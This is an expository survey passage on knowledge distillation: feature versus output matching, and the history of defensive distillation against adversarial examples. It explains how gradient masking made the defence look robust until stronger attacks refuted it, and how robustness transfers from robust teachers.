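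On CIFAR-10, a five-layer teacher with about 9 million parameters classified 90.18% of test images correctly. A 19-layer student with about 2.5 million parameters scored 91.61%, after its eleventh layer had learned to predict the output of the teacher's second layer. The smallest student had 1/36 as many parameters as the teacher, ran 13 times faster and scored 89.01%.

The student probably beat its teacher because it was deeper, and the hints mattered because they made the depth trainable. With a budget of 30 million multiplications per image, training on labels failed for networks of more than five layers and output distillation failed beyond seven, but networks that started with hints trained at 13 layers. Using the correct labels as extra targets for the hidden layers of the 19-layer network reached only 88.2% accuracy. On MNIST, where all three methods could train the same small student,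 its error was 1.9% with labels, 0.65% with soft targets and 0.51% with both soft targets and hints, so soft targets gave about nine tenths of the improvement. A year later, residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, made very deep networks much easier to train, so hints lost some of their original purpose.

### What later methods keep

A squared distance between feature vectors asks the student to reproduce every number. Later methods discard some of that information and match the rest.

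Attention transfer keeps only the places in an image where the network is active. An image network's features form a grid, with several numbers, called channels, at each position. The method squares the channels and adds them up:

$$A(f) = \sum_c f_c^2$$

Suppose a teacher has channel values (3, 4) at one position and (0, 0) at another. Its attention map is (25, 0). A student with a single channel, whose value is 5 at the first position and 0 at the second, has the same map, so the loss is zero and no regressor is needed. In practice, the maps are first scaled to unit length, which removes differences in overall magnitude.

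Relational methods train the student to preserve the geometric relations among the teacher's features for different examples. If the teacher's features for a car are closer to those for a truck than to those for a carrot, the student's should be too, even if the three points lie elsewhere in its feature space. One version compares the distances and angles between examples in the two networks. Another puts the features of $N$ examples into the rows of a matrix $H$ and compares the two networks' $HH^\top$ matrices after scaling. Each of these matrices is $N \times N$ whatever the network's width, so again the widths need not match.

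Contrastive methods preserve the information that distinguishes one example from another. They train the student to produce features that can be used to pick out the teacher's features for the same image from those for other images. *Knowledge Distillation Under Ideal Joint Classifier Assumption* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as maximising the mutual information between the student's and teacher's features, meaning how much one set reveals about the other.

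### When matching features helps

Recent controlled comparisons have found less benefit from feature matching than the early papers did. In *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) trained language models with 123 million and 735 million parameters from a 3.4-billion-parameter teacher, using the same amount of computation for each method. The table shows the best cross-entropy each method reached on held-out web text (lower is better).

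| Training method | 123M student | 735M student |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 3.063 | 2.639 |
| Output distillation | 3.005 | 2.609 |
| Outputs and features together | 3.005 | 2.608 |
| Features first, then outputs | 3.000 | 2.607 |

The two-stage method, which follows FitNets, was slightly better than output distillation at every setting tested, with most of the gain where output distillation did badly. The gain did not carry over consistently to tests of reasoning and common sense. Guigon and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found larger benefits partly because they compared methods using equal amounts of text rather than equal computation, and tuned output distillation less carefully. Most of the earlier papers also studied other kinds of language model, at a later stage of training.

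*A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (Balachandran and Prashant, 2026) tested adding feature losses to output distillation on CIFAR-100, an image dataset. A FitNets-style loss lowered accuracy in all 15 paired runs, by an average of 1.18 points for ResNets and 0.39 for MobileNetV2. The study applied the feature and output losses together, so it did not test the original two-stage FitNets procedure. In a single run with a tenth of the weight on the feature loss, the smallest student lost only 0.05 points. Attention transfer lowered accuracy by 0.25 points for the ResNets and raised it by 0.62 for MobileNetV2. For the widest ResNet, it brought the student's attention map closer to the teacher's on every one of 2,025 images, but the student was slightly less accurate than with output distillation alone.

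Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They suspected that output losses limited feature matching, so they trained most of each student on features alone and used the labels to train only the layers after the last matched one. This beat standard methods by up to 15% in accuracy on three small image datasets. The results depended heavily on which of the teacher's layers they matched, and with the usual choice the student failed to converge in 6 of 12 cases. Part of the gain may also be due to weak baselines. Their best MobileNetV2 scored 73.36% on CIFAR-100, while a version that Balachandran and Prashant adapted to small images scored 73.25% with no teacher and 75.47% with output distillation.

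Features have a clearer advantage when the outputs contain little information or are hard to compare. *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter teacher that gives its top token an average probability of 0.980, so its soft targets are almost the same as labels. Two language models may also split text into different tokens, so their token probabilities cannot be compared directly. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) compares the probabilities of longer chunks of text, and offers an optional loss on hidden states because the chunks give a sparser signal. Matching features can also be faster. In *Token Distillation* (2025), which learns input vectors for words newly added to a model's vocabulary, matching hidden states worked about as well as matching logits, and hidden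 states from an earlier layer were sufficient, which saved running the rest of the network.

Output distillation is the safer default for making a small model accurate. It also usually needs less computation and memory than feature matching, which *Local Dense Logit Relations for Enhanced Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives as the reason research has shifted towards logits.

### The exact relation between the two losses

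Let $h_t$ and $h_s$ be the teacher's and student's last hidden features, and suppose both networks use the same linear output layer $W$. Any constant in that layer cancels, so the difference between their logits is

$$z_s - z_t = W(h_s - h_t)$$

If the features are equal, so are the logits. If the features are close, the logits are close as well:

$$\|z_s - z_t\| \le \|W\|\,\|h_s - h_t\|$$

Here $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The KL divergence at temperature 1 is at most a quarter of the squared distance between the logits, so a small feature distance also guarantees a small distillation loss.

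A student can match the teacher's outputs without matching its hidden features. Suppose both models use an output layer with one logit and $W = (1, 1)$, which adds the two features. If $h_t = (3, 1)$ and $h_s = (1, 3)$, both logits are 4 and an output loss is zero, but the squared feature distance is $(-2)^2 + 2^2 = 8$. The logits match because the difference $(-2, 2)$ lies in the null space of $W$, the set of vectors that $W$ maps to zero. A student with features $(4, 2)$ is closer to the teacher, at a squared distance of 2, but its logit is 6. The two losses therefore rank these students in opposite orders.

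Squaring the logit difference shows how the two losses are related:

$$\|z_s - z_t\|^2 = (h_s - h_t)^\top W^\top W\,(h_s - h_t)$$

Matching logits with squared error is a feature-matching loss that weights each direction by how strongly the output layer responds to it, so directions in the null space get no weight. For logits that average zero, this loss is the high-temperature limit of distillation. An ordinary feature-matching loss weights every direction equally, so it can use a small student's limited capacity on differences that don't affect the current output. Those differences can matter if the output layer changes. For example, if a developer replaces $W$ with $(1, 0)$, the teacher's logit becomes 3 and the first student's becomes 1.

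All this assumes a shared output layer. When the student has its own, the difference has two parts:

$$W_s h_s - W_t h_t = (W_s - W_t)\,h_s + W_t(h_s - h_t)$$

A student's outputs can differ from the teacher's because their output layers differ or because their features differ. Feature matching reduces only the difference in features. With identical features $(3, 1)$, an output layer $(1, 1)$ gives 4 and an output layer $(1, -1)$ gives 2. Li, Chen and colleagues split a bound on the student's classification error into the same two parts. They use it to explain SimKD, which gives the student the teacher's frozen output layer and then trains it on features alone. Sharing the output layer removes that part of the bound entirely.

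Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, trained five small language models solely to match their teachers' last hidden states through a learned map. The training loss fell, but none of the students became usable. One had a perplexity of 83,248, compared with about 18 after output distillation. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, and is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. A likely reason for the failure is that the loss did nothing to keep the student's output layer compatible with its changing features.

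### Why language models are different

In an image classifier with 512 features and ten classes, the output layer has a large null space because ten logits cannot determine 512 numbers. In a language model, the output layer produces far more logits than it receives features. Qwen3-8B, for example, has a last hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

To see what the probabilities reveal, compare token $v$ with a reference token 0. In the logarithm of their ratio, the softmax's denominator cancels:

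$$\ln\frac{p_v}{p_0} = (w_v - w_0)\cdot h$$

where $w_v$ is the row of the output layer for token $v$. Each further token adds one linear equation for the unknown vector $h$. A hidden state of width $d$ needs $d$ independent equations, and hence the probabilities of $d + 1$ tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban checked this on seven models with between 1.7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and from $d + 1$ tokens onwards they could recover the full distribution on all seven. If a student shares the teacher's output layer and matches every probability exactly, it must also match the last hidden state.

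Developers can send a teacher's hidden states to the training program and still train the student to match the teacher's outputs. *Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD* (2026) describes a teacher and student with the same frozen output layer. The teacher's server returned its last hidden states, and the training program rebuilt the probabilities from them. The hidden states took up about 68 GB in total, while the logits would have taken 1.5 TB. The loss was a KL divergence between outputs, so this was ordinary output distillation.

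Matching outputs again leaves a null space when the student sees only part of the teacher's distribution. To save storage, developers often keep only the teacher's most likely tokens, perhaps 100, and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. With 64 tokens and a hidden state 4,096 wide, this leaves at least 4,033 directions free at each position. Khanbayov and Kurban showed that a loss on these rescaled probabilities has no gradient that would correct the total probability of the discarded tokens. They trained a 1-billion-parameter student on its teacher's top 256 tokens, with no label term. The teacher gave all other tokens a total probability of 2.2%. After training, the student gave them 7.8%, which was further from the teacher than when it started. A student trained on the full vocabulary gave them 4.7%.

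Even a perfect match at the last hidden state does not determine what the earlier layers compute, since different computations can produce the same vector. A close match in output probabilities constrains the model even less, because changing the last hidden state in some directions barely affects those probabilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities of 4,096 tokens are one too few to determine the hidden state, yet a distribution rebuilt from them had a KL divergence of only about $10^{-7}$ from the true one.

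In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) tested how far a model's features and behaviour can diverge. Han replaced some middle layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model with random weights, then retrained it to resemble the original. A relational loss at every layer restored the geometry of the features almost completely, with a similarity score of about 0.99 out of 1, but perplexity remained between 100 and 10,000 times worse than the original's. Output matching brought perplexity to within about 1% of the original's without aligning the features any better. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the feature loss used only the last token of each text, while the successful output loss used every token. When Han matched outputs at the last token alone, perplexity was still more than 700 times worse. The results still show that a model can recover its behaviour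 without recovering its old features.

*DistillLens* (2026) uses a loss that falls between feature matching and output matching. It applies the model's output layer to hidden states from intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, and trains the student to match the teacher's resulting word probabilities. This constrains the student's earlier layers, but mainly in directions that affect those probabilities.

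### Why separately trained networks need a learned map

The order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Suppose one network has features $(3, 1)$ and output weights $(2, 1)$, which give a logit of 7. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so its features are $(1, 3)$ and its output weights are $(1, 2)$. Its logit is also 7, and the two networks give the same output for every input. A direct feature-matching loss still gives a squared distance of 8 between their features.

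The same holds for any rotation of the features. If $Q$ is a rotation, a network can replace $h$ with $Qh$ and $W$ with $WQ^\top$, and the product $WQ^\top Qh = Wh$ does not change. Han rotated the features of one layer of a language model, and the squared distance from the originals rose to about 700,000 per input, although a matching change to the later weights would have left the outputs intact. Relational losses stayed at zero. (In real language models the cancellation is only approximate for some rotations, because the layers also rescale individual features.)

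Two networks that start from different random weights need not arrange their hidden features in the same way, even if they learn the same task. A learned map, such as the FitNets regressor, can translate one network's features into the other's. The best rotation can be calculated with a formula when the layers have equal widths, and a linear map works when the widths differ.

The map should be simple, because a powerful one can reduce the loss without the student learning anything. When Balachandran and Prashant froze the student and trained only the map, the hint loss still fell from 0.175 to 0.0073, because the map had learned to output values near zero. Scaling the features to unit length before comparing them prevented this.

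A model and its frozen copy start with the same weights, so each entry of one feature vector means the same as the corresponding entry of the other, and the two can be compared without a map. Adding a map would only weaken the constraint, because it could compensate for some of the changes that the loss is supposed to prevent. Direct comparison penalises a rotation or a shift within the null space even when the outputs stay the same, which is stricter than necessary for a developer who only wants to preserve behaviour.

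### One input or two

Defences often compare a model's features on two inputs, such as a clean photograph $x$ and an attacked version $x'$. Let $h_\theta$ be the features of the model in training and $h_0$ those of its teacher, here a frozen copy. There are three possible comparisons.

| What differs | Loss | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2$ | Training has not changed the features of the clean input |
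| The input | $\lVert h_\theta(x') - h_\theta(x)\rVert^2$ | The attack does not change the features |
| Both | $\lVert h_\theta(x') - h_0(x)\rVert^2$ | The attacked input gets the frozen model's clean features |

A loss that compares a student with its teacher on the same input preserves or transfers the teacher's behavior on that input. It does not directly constrain the student on other inputs, so a student can match its teacher on every clean training image and still differ from it under attack. If the teacher fails under attack, adding attacked images to the comparison trains the student to fail in the same way.

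A loss that compares one model's features on two inputs makes the model less sensitive to the change between them, but it contains no information about the right answer. A network that computes the same features for every photograph has a loss of zero and is useless, so this loss must be combined with another, usually the ordinary loss on labels.

Using a frozen copy for the clean input prevents that collapse, because the targets still vary from one photograph to the next. The difference then combines two effects:

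$$h_\theta(x') - h_0(x) = \big[h_\theta(x') - h_\theta(x)\big] + \big[h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the model's sensitivity to the attack, and the second is how far training has moved its clean features. Suppose the frozen copy gives $(3, 1)$ for the clean photograph, while the model in training gives $(3, 2)$ for the clean photograph and $(0, 2)$ for the attacked version. The squared distance between the attacked features and the frozen copy's clean features is 10, of which 9 comes from the attack and 1 from the drift. The two effects can partly cancel in other cases, so developers who want to keep clean behaviour often add a separate loss on clean inputs. Each of the three comparisons can use outputs instead of features.

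Whether all of these count as distillation depends on how the word is defined. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) classifies methods by what the student takes from the teacher, and lists logits, features and similarities as sources. By that definition, matching two models' features on one input is distillation. Comparing one model with itself across two inputs has the same mathematical form, but "consistency training" describes it better because there is no separate teacher. Activation consistency training, a defence for language models, takes its name from this use.

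The mixed case can reasonably be called either distillation or consistency training. It has a teacher, as in distillation, but its purpose is to make the model ignore a change in the input, as in consistency training. Researchers use these terms loosely. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher and student differ only in their prompts, but it is still called distillation because the teacher's prompt contains the solution. A clean photograph can play a similar role for a model that is looking at an attacked one. You therefore can't reliably tell from the name what a defence does, and a result for a loss that compares two models on clean inputs is not evidence about a loss that compares clean inputs with attacked ones.

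## Why did defensive distillation fail?

Defensive distillation was an early attempt to protect image classifiers with the kind of loss that Hinton's group had used for compression. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it and reported that it cut an attack's success rate from about 95% to under 0.5%. By August 2016, other researchers had shown that the distilled networks were nearly as easy to fool as ordinary ones. The defence had mostly changed the size of the logits, which disabled the attack used to test it.

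### The procedure and the argument for it

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the labelled images, dividing its logits by a high temperature $T$ (such as 20 or 100) before the softmax.
2. Run this network on its own training images and record its probabilities at the same temperature.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on those probabilities, again at temperature $T$.
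4. Discard the first network and use the second at $T = 1$.

Papernot and colleagues started from the fact that attackers use a network's gradients to find the pixels that matter most. If the gradients are large, a small change to the image can change the output a lot, so a network with smaller gradients should be harder to attack. At temperature $T$, the gradient of class $i$'s probability with respect to pixel $x_j$ is

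$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{p_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

The matrix of all these gradients is called the Jacobian. If the logits stay fixed, the factor $1/T$ makes every entry small at a high enough temperature. But the finished network runs at $T = 1$, so the argument holds only if the smoothness remains after the temperature changes. Papernot and colleagues expected it to, because changing the temperature affects neither the weights nor the ranking of the classes. They described this as an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

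They also argued that soft targets limit overfitting, which might help a network on images slightly different from its training images. But they noted that perfect training would make the second network an exact copy of the first. Since the first network has no special resistance to attack and both were trained only on clean images, any robustness had to come from the temperature or from imperfect copying. In a later test of ordinary distillation, students of a non-robust teacher had 0% robust accuracy.

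### The original results

The experiments used two nine-layer networks, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack used the Jacobian to choose a few input values and changed them by a large amount until the network gave a particular wrong answer. An attempt failed if it needed to change more than 112 values. For each dataset, the researchers tried to get 100 test images misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network.

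| Training temperature | Attack success on MNIST (%) | Attack success on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| 1 | 91 | 92.78 |
| 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. The average share of input values that an attack had to change to succeed rose from 1.55% to about 14% on MNIST and from 0.39% to about 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

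Distillation at $T = 1$ gave almost no protection, so the benefit depended on the high temperature. The evidence that the teacher mattered too seems weaker. In a control experiment, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time against a network trained with label smoothing, which has no teacher. But this network was apparently trained at the usual temperature of 1, in which case the comparison can't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the temperature.

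Two other measurements now look like warnings. First, at $T = 100$, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. Numbers that small are at the edge of what the experiment's 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Second, the distilled networks were extremely confident. At $T = 20$, the CIFAR-10 network classified 81.39% of test images correctly, and its average confidence was 81.06% when wrong answers counted as zero, so its average confidence on the images it got right was about 99.6%.

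### How temperature hid the gradients

In the Jacobian argument, the logits stay fixed as $T$ rises, but training changes them. The loss depends on the logits $z$ only through $z/T$, so a network trained at $T = 100$ can reach the same loss as an ordinary one by making its logits 100 times larger. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that on MNIST, the absolute values of an image's logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

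In the earlier car example, the logits were 4 for car, 1 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot. A network that learned the same task at $T = 100$ would have logits of about 400, 100 and −200. During training, dividing these by 100 gives the same probabilities as before. When $T$ is set back to 1, the truck's probability is about $e^{-300}$, or $10^{-130}$, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero.

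An attack that raises the cross-entropy loss follows the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i (q_i - y_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The table shows the factor $q_i - y_i$ for each class.

| Network | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at $T = 1$ | −0.050 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Distilled, at $T = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
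| Distilled, at $T = 100$ | −0.050 | 0.047 | 0.002 |

With zeros in every column, the gradient is zero for every pixel, so it gives the attack no direction in which to change the image. But the network's decisions are the same as before, because the decision boundary lies where the two highest logits are equal, and multiplying all the logits by 100 does not move it. Suppose a small change to the photograph moves the ordinary network's logits to 2.4, 2.5 and −2, so that it classifies the photograph as "garbage truck". The same change moves the distilled network's logits to 240, 250 and −200, which produces the same wrong classification.

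The distilled network's output is therefore flat around most images and extremely steep at the boundary between classes, where the probabilities change about 100 times faster than an ordinary network's. The network resists infinitesimal changes to an image, but not larger changes that are still too small for a person to notice. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences of this kind.

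Papernot's group attacked distilled networks using the gradients of the output probabilities, and the attack failed because those gradients vanished. The attack's original form used the gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, but it failed too. It treated a change in any logit as equally important, even for a class so unlikely that the change had no effect on the answer. Larger logits made this flaw worse, so the attack rejected useful changes to the image.

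### The corrected evaluations

Carlini and Wagner corrected the attack for the size of the logits and made two smaller changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of attempts against an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. This success rate was enough to refute the original result. Against an ordinary network, the attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed to change slightly more pixels. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks. The comparison is therefore not evidence that distillation makes a network weaker.

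The following month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) gave a fairer comparison in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They developed three stronger attacks, each designed to keep a different measure of change to the image small. All three succeeded on every image tested, with and without distillation. The table shows the average change each attack needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

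| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to one value | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where two of the three measures rose by more than 75%. But the largest change was still 0.023, or about 6/255, which is below the usual benchmark limit of 8/255.

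They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the stronger attack, temperature was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with the size of the change needed to fool the network.

Two further tests did not use the distilled network's gradients. The first took images made to fool an ordinary network and tested them on the distilled one. If the ordinary network misclassified the images with high enough confidence, nearly all of them fooled the distilled network too, although the confidence required was higher than for transfer between two ordinary networks.

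The second came from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), whose attack uses only the class a network predicts. Multiplying the logits cannot affect such an attack, so it measures the actual distance to the decision boundary. The median squared change was 0.0036 for an ordinary MNIST network and 0.0042 for a distilled one. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.0000056 to 0.000013, about a 50% increase in distance. Distillation may therefore have moved the boundary slightly on CIFAR-10, but with only one network of each kind, the difference could be chance.

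### Papernot and McDaniel's replies

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) appeared a few days after Carlini and Wagner's first paper and reported new results in the defence's favour, without mentioning the refutation. On MNIST, the success rate of the one-step gradient attack fell from 88.03% on an ordinary network to under 1.5% on a network distilled at $T = 100$. This added little, because the one-step attack relies on the same gradients that distillation makes vanish. Carlini and Wagner reported that distilled networks still resisted the one-step attack after a correction for the size of the logits. They said they did not know why, and it remains unexplained. But resistance to a one-step attack is weak evidence of robustness, as Mądry's group later showed.

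In the second reply, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel conceded that attackers could now evade the defence. They said it suffered from gradient masking, destroying the gradients that some attacks need "instead of reducing the model's error". They also accepted that adversarial examples made on an undefended network worked against a distilled one.

They proposed a new version that kept the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network trains as usual and then processes each training image about 20 times, with a random selection of its units switched off each time. If its logits vary a lot between passes, it is uncertain about the image. The second network has an extra output class for outliers. Its target for each image splits the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, with more going to the outlier class when the first network was uncertain.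 An extra loss term addresses small perturbations.

This version shares little with the original except the use of two networks. It doesn't use a high temperature, and its targets no longer include the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes, which were the original reason for using soft targets.

On MNIST, the new network classified 97.28% of clean images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one, and flagged fewer than 1% of them as outliers. Three attacks fooled the undefended network between 90.8% and 96.0% of the time. Against two of them, the new network either recovered the right digit or flagged an outlier for a large share of images with a Euclidean change below 4. Above about 5, the changes began to alter the digit itself. The third attack, an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, still succeeded at some settings.

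Papernot and McDaniel claimed that the new version made a network more robust near its test images with a reasonable loss of accuracy. Attacks made on a separate network worked about as well as direct attacks, and they took this as a sign that gradient masking was less likely. They still saw an advantage in a defence that did not require the developer to generate adversarial examples. They called their evaluation preliminary. It covered one small network and one easy dataset, and they did not describe an attack designed around the new outlier class.

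### What changed in testing

The original proposal claimed that defensive distillation would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were close to optimal against any model and attackers who knew about the defence had no clear way to exploit it. Carlini and Wagner's attack disproved this within a year. Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to find out why an attack fails on their defence and to look for an argument that nobody could adapt the attack to succeed. They also recommended testing with a strong attack and checking whether adversarial examples from an unprotected network also fool the defended one. Testing defences with adaptive attacks later became a standard expectation.

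The problem with large logits also influenced the design of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel and divided its logits by a constant. PGD then gave a much lower and more accurate figure for its robustness. To avoid having to choose the constant, they built one of AutoAttack's components around a loss that does not depend on the logits' scale:

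$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The ordinary car classifier gives $-3/6 = -0.5$ and the distilled one gives $-300/600 = -0.5$, so the attack uses the same value for both networks.

The mistake has recurred in defences that do not use distillation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) tested a method that gives some training images more weight than others. The method appeared robust to standard PGD, but rescaling the logits showed that this robustness was only apparent.

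Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave the clearest demonstration, which required no training. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, they lowered the softmax temperature of a finished language model that classified film reviews, which made it extremely confident without changing its decisions. Its accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 88.96%, but its accuracy under one attack that replaces words appeared to rise from 20.42% to 59.29%. PGD-based adversarial training had raised accuracy under that attack to only 26.70%. Nearly all of the apparent gain disappeared once they adjusted the temperature to suit the attack. They also found that a step in one adversarial training method accidentally made models overconfident, with the same effect, and urged researchers to try different temperatures in every robustness test.

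### Does anyone still defend the method?

Recent surveys still list defensive distillation. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives the original figures of 95% and 0.5%, while *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the method is not enough on its own and needs to be combined with others, such as adversarial training.

Some researchers still argue for training at a high temperature without distillation. Raina and colleagues report that it gives text classifiers some genuine robustness to unseen attacks.

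The case for image classifiers is much weaker. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at $T = 100$ and tested it at $T = 1$. It kept 94.29% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 0% for the same network trained at $T = 1$. That would be far above the 75.28% of the most robust model on the RobustBench list at the same perturbation limit of 8/255. But the network's accuracy was only 37.32% under Carlini and Wagner's attack at that limit, so most of the robustness it showed against PGD was not real.

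Xuan and colleagues argue that testing at $T = 1$ leaves the attack's gradients intact, but defensive distillation used the same combination of temperatures, and that combination hid the gradients. They also found that PGD barely changed the network's logits, which would be expected if PGD had no useful gradient to follow. They acknowledge that the network is vulnerable to attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, and attribute its resistance to PGD to a weakness in PGD.

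Language model researchers now also use "distillation defense" in an unrelated sense, to mean a way to stop other developers from copying a model by training on its outputs. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that researchers can overestimate these defenses too if they do not specify what the attacker can do.

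## Can a student inherit robustness from a robust teacher?

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) used teachers that adversarial training had already made robust, whereas the teacher in defensive distillation was not robust. They found that a student can acquire much of such a teacher's robustness, but training the student only on clean images worked with only some teachers. Adding attacked images to the student's training worked with more teachers. Later researchers found that even the most robust teachers can produce poor students.

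### Distillation on clean images alone

Goldblum's group distilled several teachers into MobileNetV2, using ordinary distillation on clean images. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack at the 8/255 limit. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that adds a KL divergence between the network's own outputs on clean and attacked images to the usual loss on clean images.

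| Teacher | Teacher, clean (%) | Teacher, attacked (%) | Student, clean (%) | Student, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.75 | 0.0 | 93.53 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 76.54 | 44.46 | 76.86 | 38.21 |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet | 84.41 | 45.75 | 92.49 | 5.46 |
| TRADES WideResNet | 84.92 | 56.61 | 85.60 | 21.69 |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet, on CIFAR-100 | 59.90 | 28.36 | 25.54 | 1.30 |

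The student distilled from the robust ResNet-18 reached 86% of its teacher's robust accuracy without training on any attacked images. Clean distillation was also faster than adversarial training, taking about 5 hours for a MobileNetV2 instead of 41.

The student got its robustness from the teacher's soft probabilities. When Goldblum's group gave the correct labels 1% of the weight in the loss, the student's robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 28.36%, and at 5% it fell to 9.65%. Random flips and crops of the training images raised robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%, probably because the student was then trained to match the teacher's outputs on more inputs.

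The WideResNets have about four times as many parameters as the ResNet-18, but their students inherited much less robustness. The student with 92.49% clean accuracy and 5.46% robust accuracy looks more like an ordinary network than like its teacher. One possible reason is that a large network becomes very confident on its training images, so its soft targets are almost the same as labels. Goldblum's group did not test this explanation, but it fits their results with small label weights.

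*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) casts doubt on clean distillation even between identical architectures. It used a seven-layer network as both teacher and student and measured robustness with AutoAttack. At the 8/255 limit, the teacher had 42.48% robust accuracy and the student 0.52%. At 2/255, the teacher had 72.41% and the student 30.72%. Goldblum's experiments came before AutoAttack, so the 38.21% may be too high, although the two groups also used different networks.

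### Adversarially robust distillation

To transfer robustness more reliably, Goldblum's group combined distillation with adversarial training. Their method, adversarially robust distillation or ARD, minimises

$$L = \lambda\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}(x)\,\|\,q^{(T)}(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,H\big(y,\,q^{(T)}(x)\big)$$

Here $p^{(T)}(x)$ is the teacher's softened distribution for the clean image. The developer can compute it once and store it. $q^{(T)}(x+\delta)$ is the student's distribution for an attacked version of that image. Ten steps of PGD find the perturbation $\delta$ by raising the student's cross-entropy on the true label, so the attack changes as the student learns. The last term trains the student on labels for clean images. Goldblum's group usually left it out by setting $\lambda = 1$.

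ARD compares the student's output on the attacked image with the teacher's output on the clean image. TRADES instead uses the network's own output on the clean image as the target for the attacked one.

When $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, ARD is exactly adversarial training with soft labels, as Melis and colleagues proved. As in ordinary distillation, the gradient on each of the student's logits is the gap between the two probabilities, but here they come from different versions of the image:

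$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = q_i(x+\delta) - p_i(x)$$

Suppose an attack on the car photograph changes the student's logits for car, garbage truck and carrot to 1, 2 and 0. The student now gives these classes probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The table compares the gradient for the correct label with the gradients for a confident teacher and an uncertain one.

| Target for the attacked photograph | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
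|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label (1, 0, 0) | −0.76 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Confident teacher (0.950, 0.047, 0.002) | −0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Uncertain teacher (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | −0.26 | 0.27 | −0.01 |

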